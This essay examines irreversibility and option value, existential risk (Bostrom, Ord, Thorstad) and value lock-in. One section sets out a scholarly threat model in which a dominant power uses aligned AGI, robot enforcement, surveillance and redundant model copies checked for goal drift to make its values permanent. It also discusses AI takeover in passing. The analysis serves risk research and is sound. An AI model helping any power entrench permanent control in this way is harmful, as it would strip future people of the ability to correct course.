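# Irreversible Outcomes and Option Value in the Ethics of Existential Risk

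## Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

An outcome is irreversible when it is impossible to undo, or so difficult or expensive to undo that nobody will. In his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders, published in April 2016, the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that some decisions are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*). He called these one-way doors and wanted companies to make such decisions slowly, after a lot of consultation. He thought most decisions were two-way doors, which could be made quickly because people can reverse them if they dislike the result.

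Philosophers ask the same question about humanity as a whole. Many of them hold some form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Their central worry is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Maxipok, a rule of thumb from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to maximise the probability of avoiding one. Other writers worry about value lock-in, where the values of those in power become very unlikely ever to change. Many start from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right rather than about the facts. Some of them propose a Long Reflection, a period for working out what future to aim for before humanity takes irreversible steps.

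Bezos was at least as worried about excessive caution as about haste. He complained that large organisations put small reversible decisions through the slow process suited to big permanent ones, which leads to "unthoughtful risk aversion" and less invention. In the next year's letter to Amazon shareholders, he wrote that most decisions should be made with about 70% of the information one would like to have, and that people who wait for 90% are usually being slow. His reason was that a company good at correcting its course may lose little by being wrong. This reasoning does not apply to one-way doors, because those decisions cannot be corrected.

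Releasing an AI model can be reversible or irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it overnight, but one that publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model both ways in under two weeks. In late October 2026 it opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users of its own services and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. The weights then went up on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) noted that outsiders could now run the model independently. Moonshot can still delete its own page there, but not the copies on other people's machines. As a precaution, the company cut hacking data before it released the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot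 releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

### Why waiting can be worth paying for

Irreversibility matters even to someone who is neutral about risk and cares only about average outcomes. Such a person still has reason to treat a permanent gamble differently from other gambles. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper, explained why in 1974.

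In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that authorities can either preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Logging is effectively irreversible, but the authorities can still log a preserved forest next year. If they will know more by then about what the forest is worth, comparing only the average benefits of the two options undervalues preservation, because it leaves out the chance to choose again with better knowledge.

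Economists usually call the missing amount quasi-option value. It is a kind of option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open when the chooser may learn something in the meantime. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that it is called "quasi" because "option value" was already the name of an older concept, which, unlike quasi-option value, depends on dislike of risk.

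A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose an irreversible action will turn out to be worth +10 with probability 0.6, or −10 with probability 0.4. Its expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up) is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

Doing nothing is worth 0, so acting now looks like a good idea. But suppose the chooser can also wait, and that waiting costs 1 and reveals which case holds. If the news is good, the chooser acts and gains 10. If the news is bad, the chooser stays put and gains nothing. Waiting is then worth

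0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5.

The preference for waiting in this example doesn't depend on risk aversion. A chooser who cares only about the average outcome still prefers to wait, because waiting gives up 1 to remove a 40% chance of losing 10.

Now suppose the chooser learns nothing by waiting. The chooser then faces the same gamble, worth 2, but has lost 1 through the delay. Waiting is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1, so acting now is better. Delay is valuable here only because of what the chooser can learn during it.

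Fisher gives the general version. Let P be the future benefit of preserving the forest and D the future benefit of developing it, both unknown today. A chooser who will learn the truth before deciding can expect E[max(P, D)], the average of whichever turns out better. A chooser who has to decide blind gets only max(E[P], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The option value is the difference:

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

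The value of learning which of two options is better before choosing can never be negative. In every case, the better option is at least as good as the one chosen without that knowledge, so it is at least as good on average too. The formula for this value contains only averages, so it does not assume any aversion to risk.

In the small example the difference is 6 − 2 = 4, so 4 is the most that anyone should pay for the wait. In Bernanke (1980), *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, firms invest only when delaying a project would cost more than the information is worth. The term "quasi-option value" has two slightly different meanings in the literature. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, uses it for the value of the learning itself, which is 4 here. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, defines it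 as the net gain from waiting over the best immediate choice, which is 5 − 2 = 3.

The same arithmetic shows why Bezos wanted speed at two-way doors. Suppose that acting reveals which case holds, and that in the bad case the chooser can return to the starting point at a total loss of k. Acting now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × k. This is more than 5 whenever k is below 2.5, so the chooser should then act at once. When k reaches 10, going back loses as much as staying, and the door is effectively one-way. Irreversibility therefore comes in degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* also stresses this, noting that some effects fade when people stop sustaining them and that people can reverse others through deliberate effort.

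### When waiting pays

Three conditions held in the example, and waiting loses its point if any one of them fails.

Information has to arrive. As the OECD chapter puts it, if nothing can resolve the ignorance, there is nothing to gain by delay. The information need not be perfect, though. Suppose that waiting yields only a hint, which is right with probability q whichever case holds, and that the chooser acts when the hint is good. Waiting is then worth 10q − 5, which beats acting now only if the hint is right more than 70% of the time. (The match with Bezos's 70% is a coincidence. His figure is a share of the information one would like, not the reliability of a test.)

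The option also has to stay open. If the opportunity might vanish during the wait, the chooser may gain knowledge that is no longer useful. With perfect information and a probability s that the opportunity survives, waiting is worth 6s − 1, so it beats acting now only when s is above one half. In many real cases, a rival acts first or the opportunity expires, and the chooser learns the best choice too late to make it.

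Whoever chooses later must also use what they learn. If they will act whatever the news, waiting is again worth 1. This condition is easy to overlook because it concerns people rather than probabilities. Sunstein illustrates it with the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they commit to it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts may need to halt a project that went ahead without the study, since officials share an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". Even an excellent study may change nothing if it arrives halfway through construction. Similarly, the twelve days or so that Moonshot hosted its model before publishing the weights were useful as a trial only if bad news could have stopped the release, and the company had already announced the deadline.

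It can make sense to pay to remove a later choice when whoever makes it is likely to choose worse than the present decision-maker, for example because they are more short-sighted or under pressure from an interest group. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value" and gives the example of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the 1974 result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the amount invested. Other choices about how much to invest can be more complicated. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher 2002) discusses a firm that must install its machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to install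 more machines at the start rather than fewer. Some economists read cases like this as failures of the rule, but Narain and colleagues argue that a chooser who expects to learn should move towards the most flexible position, which is not always the smallest investment. They accept two exceptions, which they think are special and probably unimportant in practice.

There is little evidence on the size of the effect. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified keeping more forest in Costa Rica but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forest was worth to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a far larger effect when they surveyed 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa. The value people put on being able to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what they would pay, on average, for the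 improvement. The sample was small and the question was hypothetical, and I would not expect either result to carry over to other cases.

### Permanent is not the same as bad

Bezos defines a one-way door as a decision that is both "consequential" and "irreversible", and both conditions are necessary. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein points out, but nobody thinks it calls for special precautions. Likewise, in the example above, the gain of 10 was as permanent as the loss of 10. Permanence is a reason for alarm only when the change is for the worse and fairly large.

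Another difficulty is that in one sense everything is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working will never get the afternoon back. Sunstein concludes that people who worry about irreversible harm must mean something narrower, and he suggests two possible meanings.

In one sense, a decision is irreversible if it incurs a cost that nobody can recover. A firm that spends money on advertising, or on a machine with little resale value, has sunk that money. Economists use the word in this sense, and the whole argument about waiting depends on it. Sunk costs can lie on both sides of a decision, so the argument does not always favour caution, about the environment or anything else. Sunstein's main case is climate change. The judge Richard Posner argued that modest cuts in emissions now buy an option to stop warming more cheaply later, since greenhouse gases stay in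 the air for so long. But money spent on cleaner power plants is also gone for good, and other writers have argued for waiting for that reason. Option value alone cannot settle the dispute. Someone has to estimate how likely and how large the losses are on each side, and when Sunstein does so, he favours larger cuts. The small example avoided this problem by assuming that waiting cost 1 and did no other damage.

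The other meaning of irreversibility is the loss of something irreplaceable. When a species of tiger dies out, people mourn something that neither money nor another animal can replace, not an unrecoverable expense. This loss counts even if no new information is coming, since a person who knew everything about tigers, and so had nothing to gain from waiting, could still regard their extinction as a special kind of loss. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) extends the same distinction to medicine and public health and says that the two conceptions "fit different problems".

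Something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable. People regularly give up a good deal, but not everything they have, to protect a species or a friendship. Calling a loss irreplaceable therefore does not settle how much anyone should sacrifice to prevent it.

Human extinction would be irreversible in both of Sunstein's senses. It would destroy something irreplaceable, and it would end all later choices, since nobody would be left to learn anything or change course.

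## Why a permanent catastrophe is given special weight

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, even though the first war would already kill nearly everyone. He thought most people would say the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths could deprive humanity of nearly all of its history.

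Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. Today there would be about 80 million of them, and if their descendants never rebuilt a civilisation, the difference in badness between the two wars would be much smaller. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) quotes the comparison and allows for this case, because it defines existential risk to include the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential as well as extinction.

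Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, which are permanent for different reasons. Human extinction is permanent because nobody remains to undo it. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach technological maturity, Bostrom's term for having productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Their civilization might collapse and never recover, level off, or repeatedly collapse and recover. Permanence is the hardest part of this class to believe. Bostrom says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not rebuild, and that a cycle of collapses becomes less likely to continue the longer it goes on.

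In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Bostrom uses "irremediably" to mean that nobody could feasibly put it right. One of his examples is a rich world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people. In subsequent ruination, a mature civilisation starts well but later permanently ruins its prospects. Calling a future flawed or ruined requires a value judgement, whereas extinction and stagnation are matters of fact.

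### How large the loss is

To measure the loss, Bostrom counts the people who would otherwise have lived. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. He then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

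10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives.

This is his cautious figure, which leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. Even if that number has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than saving a billion people. (Bostrom gives the gain as 10²⁰ lives. His own inputs make it 10³⁰, though by that stage ten more zeros hardly change the argument.)

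Almost all of this weight comes from people who do not exist yet. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does a similar calculation that seems to leave them out. By his estimate, lowering the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, about a thousandth of the people now alive. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, the same reduction would save ten trillion in expectation. Someone who gives no weight to possible future people therefore still has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but it is the ordinary reason to prevent eight billion deaths. For that person, Parfit's step from 99% to 100% of people killed is smaller than the step from none to 99%.

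Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it happens or whether the person already exists. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes several groups who might not accept Bostrom's conclusion. Some philosophers hold "person-affecting" views, roughly that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and it is unclear how bad extinction is on such views. Others give so much priority to reducing suffering that they may not regard extinction as bad. Still others think humans harm other animals so much that an early end to humanity would be for the best.

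Bostrom also offers reasons that don't depend on adding up lives. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and he suggests that people may have a duty to pass on what their ancestors left them. These are good reasons to regard extinction as a terrible loss, but they don't produce a figure like a hundred million lives, so they are less help in deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

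Bostrom uses the size of the loss to derive maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome". He says it is at best a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", since people have other moral ends. He intends it as a guide to priorities for people who want to help humanity as a whole.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can make extinction impossible. For example, Bostrom points out that a change in the vacuum of space may have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst case is extinction whatever anyone does, so maximin implies that everyone should "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok does not imply this, because people can make extinction less likely even though they cannot rule it out.

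### What it means to lose potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential alone, which happens when humanity gets locked into a bad set of futures. He lists extinction, an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia as three ways this could happen. He excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if people would eventually come through them. He also argues that humanity cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, since there would be no second chance.

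In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, according to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Most of this risk came from AI not aligned with human values (1 in 10) and from pandemics (1 in 30). He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These were best guesses, usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten.

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that none of the risk estimates had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought the nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of an arms treaty and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. For pandemics and AI he saw changes in both directions. He found it hopeful that language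 models are not inherently agents, though he expected that people would be able to make agents out of them, as they since have. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines partly as AI capable of taking over the world, and favoured a moratorium on superintelligence.

Greaves considers whether "potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. One problem is that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, that a future under the dictatorship is worth nothing, and that freedom was certain before the takeover. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so on this definition humanity has lost no potential, even though the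 expected value of the future has dropped from 100 to about 1.

Ord has considered another meaning of "potential", the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this too, because such a dictatorship is a catastrophe partly because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course under it. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition based on expected value in *Existential risk and existential hope* (2015).

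Greaves argues that a loss need not be permanent to be as bad as extinction. She imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, when life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, even though it would end within two centuries. She says the definition might include permanence to exclude such unrealistic cases, since the catastrophes that worry people in practice all involve lasting losses. In this argument, permanence matters because it makes the loss large. Someone who mourns a species as irreplaceable, in Sunstein's sense, objects to the loss for a different reason.

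### If the danger never passes

Multiplying a small reduction in this century's risk by the whole future makes sense only if the people who survive this century can expect to survive later ones too. The philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Suppose that every century of human existence is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, both this century and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

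v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With Ord's estimate of one in six, this comes to 5v. Now suppose someone removes this century's risk entirely. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, worth v, and enters the next one with the same prospects it had before, worth 5v. The total is 6v, so even a perfect safety effort this century adds only v, the value of one more century.

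The gain is the same whatever the level of risk. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v rather than 5v, but removing the risk for one century still adds only v. This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value, because if the risk is high in every century, the future is probably short.

Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would raise the value of reducing risk. In the simple model, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for one century is worth 0.1v. The same cut is worth 0.5v if the value of each century grows in proportion to time, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. Without any growth in value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of v.

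The best reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Humanity may be going through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. The future after this century is worth 9,999v if humanity survives to reach it, and removing this century's risk adds about 1,667v instead of v.

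Thorstad accepts that this could make the argument work, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table shows his results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
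| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

With fifty dangerous centuries ahead, it hardly matters how safe the world would be afterwards, because humanity would almost certainly not get there.

There are several reasons to expect the risk to fall. Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilisation would probably be safe, because it would live on many planets and so could survive a disaster on one, it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could foresee trouble. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, as people grow richer they care less about extra consumption and have more to lose, so a society that uses its resources optimally spends more and more on safety. Under a range of assumptions, this spending drives the risk towards zero.

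Thorstad doubts that any of this would reduce the risk enough, or soon enough. Space colonies would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry people most come from technology. Real governments also tend to spend too little on safety that benefits the whole world. Thorstad thinks the arguments about wisdom lack detail. Even if all countries united, the new state would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country that now has 5% of the world's population.

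These doubts are reasonable, but Thorstad sets aside what may be the most important case. Some people think AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He says this raises too many questions for one paper. Since AI is also the largest risk on Ord's list, a forecast of risk in later centuries that leaves it out is incomplete.

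The reply can also make a difference even if it is improbable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 1 in 10,000 after this century, and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six forever. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 168v, nearly all of which comes from the less likely possibility. Taken further, this reasoning leads to what philosophers call fanaticism, where tiny probabilities of enormous gains outweigh everything else. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on a forecast about later centuries for which there is little evidence, and on how far one trusts expected value when probabilities are small.

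### If someone else takes humanity's place

Another objection, made by the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), is that human extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at around 50%. Taking both chances as one half, the probability that nobody would replace humanity is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be just as good, preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody could replace us.

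Taken alone, this is a modest correction to Bostrom's sum, reducing a hundred million expected lives to twenty-five million. The probabilities are also guesses, and Bostrom is less optimistic. He thinks it "very far from certain" that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth, and points out that it might lack the qualities people have reason to value.

The objection has a larger effect on what someone must believe to favour preventing extinction. They must think that a future with civilisation is better than an empty one, and also that the replacements would not be much better than humans. MacAskill makes a similar point about AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long term has to judge that civilisation worse than a human one.

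Bezos's rule sorts consequential decisions by whether people can undo them. The reasoning behind maxipok also depends on how much might be lost and how likely the loss is, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Ord recounts that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States put its nuclear forces on an unprecedented level of alert. The order was a two-way door, since the government could cancel it. Under maxipok it still called for great care, because while it was in force it may have raised the chance of a war from which civilisation would never have recovered.

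## How a society's values could become permanent

Humanity could survive every disaster and still lose the ability to change course if its values became fixed. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass. Society can still take many shapes, but at some point it may set and become much harder to change. Schliesser (2022) writes in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that this view depends on three contentious claims: that society is fairly plastic today, that people can shape its future values, and that history shows a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity".

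One of MacAskill's examples, which Giving What We Can's *Book review* mentions, is the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival philosophies competed for influence. Confucianism later won official support and kept it, with interruptions, for about two thousand years before losing it. Examples like this show that a society's values can last a long time, but not that they can become permanent. To argue that they can, MacAskill relies mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can.

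### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by how predictable the future is. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has a real chance afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of powerful actors. Many different values could have prevailed before the lock-in, but afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

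Ord describes lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it doesn't specify who is unable to change them. An AI built to dislike a certain change might still be able to make it. MacAskill also thinks that in the central cases the rulers could change society but never will. The outcome is still irreversible, because nobody will undo it.

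Lock-in can be good or bad on this definition. Extinction is a lock-in event, and so is a lasting guarantee of basic human rights. The definition also doesn't distinguish a rash decree from the view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this is a drawback.

### How an AGI could enforce a constitution

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last, but Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have brought regimes down: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI could weaken or remove all four. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill restates their argument as a series of steps.

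The process starts when a dominant power, which could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, writes a constitution that it wants to preserve indefinitely. The constitution can be very detailed, because an AGI can store far more of the writers' intentions than a text can. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, but an AGI that had discussed thousands of hard cases with a constitution's writers could judge cases they had never considered.

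The dominant power then aligns the AGI, which means giving it the goal of enforcing the constitution. In 2022 Finnveden and colleagues wrote that nobody had solved the general problem of aligning AI, but they thought a dominant power would face an easier version. Its AGI would only need to be about as capable as a human, and could be slow and expensive because the power could ban competing systems. The AGI's values would only have to be close to those of its makers.

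Next, the AGI needs the means of enforcement. It could run the government itself, or the dominant power could build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, so that no general could turn the army against the regime. The AGI could also watch the population. Finnveden and colleagues note that in 2022 about $10 an hour could rent computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's, and they expected the price to fall. They think a regime could probably manage with less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building extremely destructive weapons or escaping to parts of space it didn't control.

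The power also stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Copies protect against small errors too, because the computer replaces any damaged copy with the majority version. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The data can therefore last far longer than the machines that hold it.

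Copying preserves the original AGI, but the working versions have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. The power therefore reloads the original from time to time to check whether later versions still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several fresh copies in different ways and letting them discuss the answer. If some argument kept changing the copies' goals, a cautious regime could keep its AIs away from that argument, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

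This check is the least certain part of the mechanism. A fresh copy has to learn about a changed world before judging it, and it may be hard to tell whether a new verdict comes from drifting goals or better information. Finnveden and colleagues know of no convincing objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, since it could accept complete stagnation to remain stable. They also think there is at least a 20% chance that a society stable for trillions of years is feasible. These claims are mainly about whether such stability is possible, rather than whether anyone would create it.

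### Immortal rulers and designed minds

MacAskill describes other ways technology could preserve values. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep rulers in power for longer, although the effect might be small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators presumably lose power for reasons other than ageing, so in MacAskill's example Stalin's copies matter more than his longer life.

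Values could also persist if people designed the minds that came after them. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator who could choose citizens' preferences wouldn't need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. A free society might also make its values permanent without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works like this too, it could stop once each generation designs the next to share its opinions. People might even edit their own minds, for example to become permanently certain of their religion.

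### How much this century could settle

In the same 2025 essay, MacAskill estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a fall means that events this century will have partly settled how good the future will be. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with a 50% chance of each. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, the chance of the good future had moved to either 79% or 21%. Much would then be settled, but either future could still happen.

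MacAskill attributes most of this reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, such as a concentration of power among people or the division of space between rival groups. He cites a forecast on the site Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%, and notes that rulers have often tried to wipe out competing beliefs. In the thirteenth century, for instance, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars of southern France killed about 200,000 people. This evidence is reason to take lock-in seriously, but "about a third" is MacAskill's personal judgement, and someone who accepted all of it could reasonably choose a much lower or higher figure.

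### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of MacAskill's book but doubts its account of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it, and it "consistently rots".

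Unlike the AGI mechanism, human organisations have to rely on people, who die, disagree and have aims of their own. No firm can bring back its founders in their original state to examine every new manager. Hanson's examples therefore don't show that the AGI mechanism would fail. But they show that long life alone does little to make values permanent, and that the argument depends mostly on whether the checks for drift would work.

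Hanson also objects that a lasting takeover would require one AI to quickly become more capable than all of humanity, an event often called "foom". He thinks this is unlikely and sees no other scenario in MacAskill's book that could produce permanent global control.

Finnveden and colleagues don't assume such a leap, because they ask what would be possible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up a lasting institution. MacAskill's later essay also describes slower routes. Two rivals could build AGIs to enforce a treaty between them. A government secure for only ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then use those to secure another forty. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, groups that settled different ones could each keep their values without anyone ruling them all. However, MacAskill also expects AI progress to become so fast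 that a small lead could make one country or alliance dominant. This is close to what Hanson doubts, so the likelihood of a takeover remains disputed.

Hanson also points out that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens could end a lock-in, and expect the first encounter to be billions of years away. A lock-in may therefore not last forever. But Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives covered only a billion years, so a lock-in that ended when aliens arrived could still have shaped all of those lives.

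Hanson is more worried about MacAskill's remedy. He thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between societies, to give people time to reflect, could itself make their values permanent.

### When the safer choice is worse

If lasting changes can make the future somewhat better or worse without ruining it, then maxipok, which looks only at the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, may leave out something important. To show this, MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, compare an action x with a baseline b, in which people waste the time or money they could have used. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the gain from the action is

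ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

Maxipok covers only the first term, which is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second term is the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe.

MacAskill and Assadi then imagine that small terrorist groups have biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future is worth 100 without the government, then Pb = 0.99, Kb = 100, Px = 1 and Kx = 95. The change in expected value is

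0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The government would lower the expected value from 99 to 95, yet it is the right choice under maxipok because it removes the risk. If the terrorists posed a 10% risk, however, the government would raise the expected value from 90 to 95 and would be the better choice. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but not how often.

Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, whatever anyone did. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, Kx and Kb are almost equal for every action, so the second term hardly matters. Bostrom suggested a similar idea when he wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

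MacAskill and Assadi consider several reasons for believing that nearly every future would be either close to ideal or almost worthless. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or deliberately avoid finding out. Another is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and most surviving civilisations might come close to it. But there seems to be no matching limit to how bad a future can be, so surviving futures could still differ enormously in value. A third is that the best way of using resources may produce thousands of times more value than nearly all the others, which would make every future that missed it almost worthless by comparison. They are undecided about this last argument.

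They also give two general arguments against Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide the future's resources between them. If groups controlling 30% of the resources used them in the best way, and the rest produced almost nothing of value, the future would achieve about 30% of its potential. Anything that changed the groups' shares would change the total. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that with a very large number of groups the differences would average out, so most surviving futures would be about equally good. That would be true if the groups' values varied independently, but not if a single event, such as the first rules for settling space, could favour the same kind of group everywhere.

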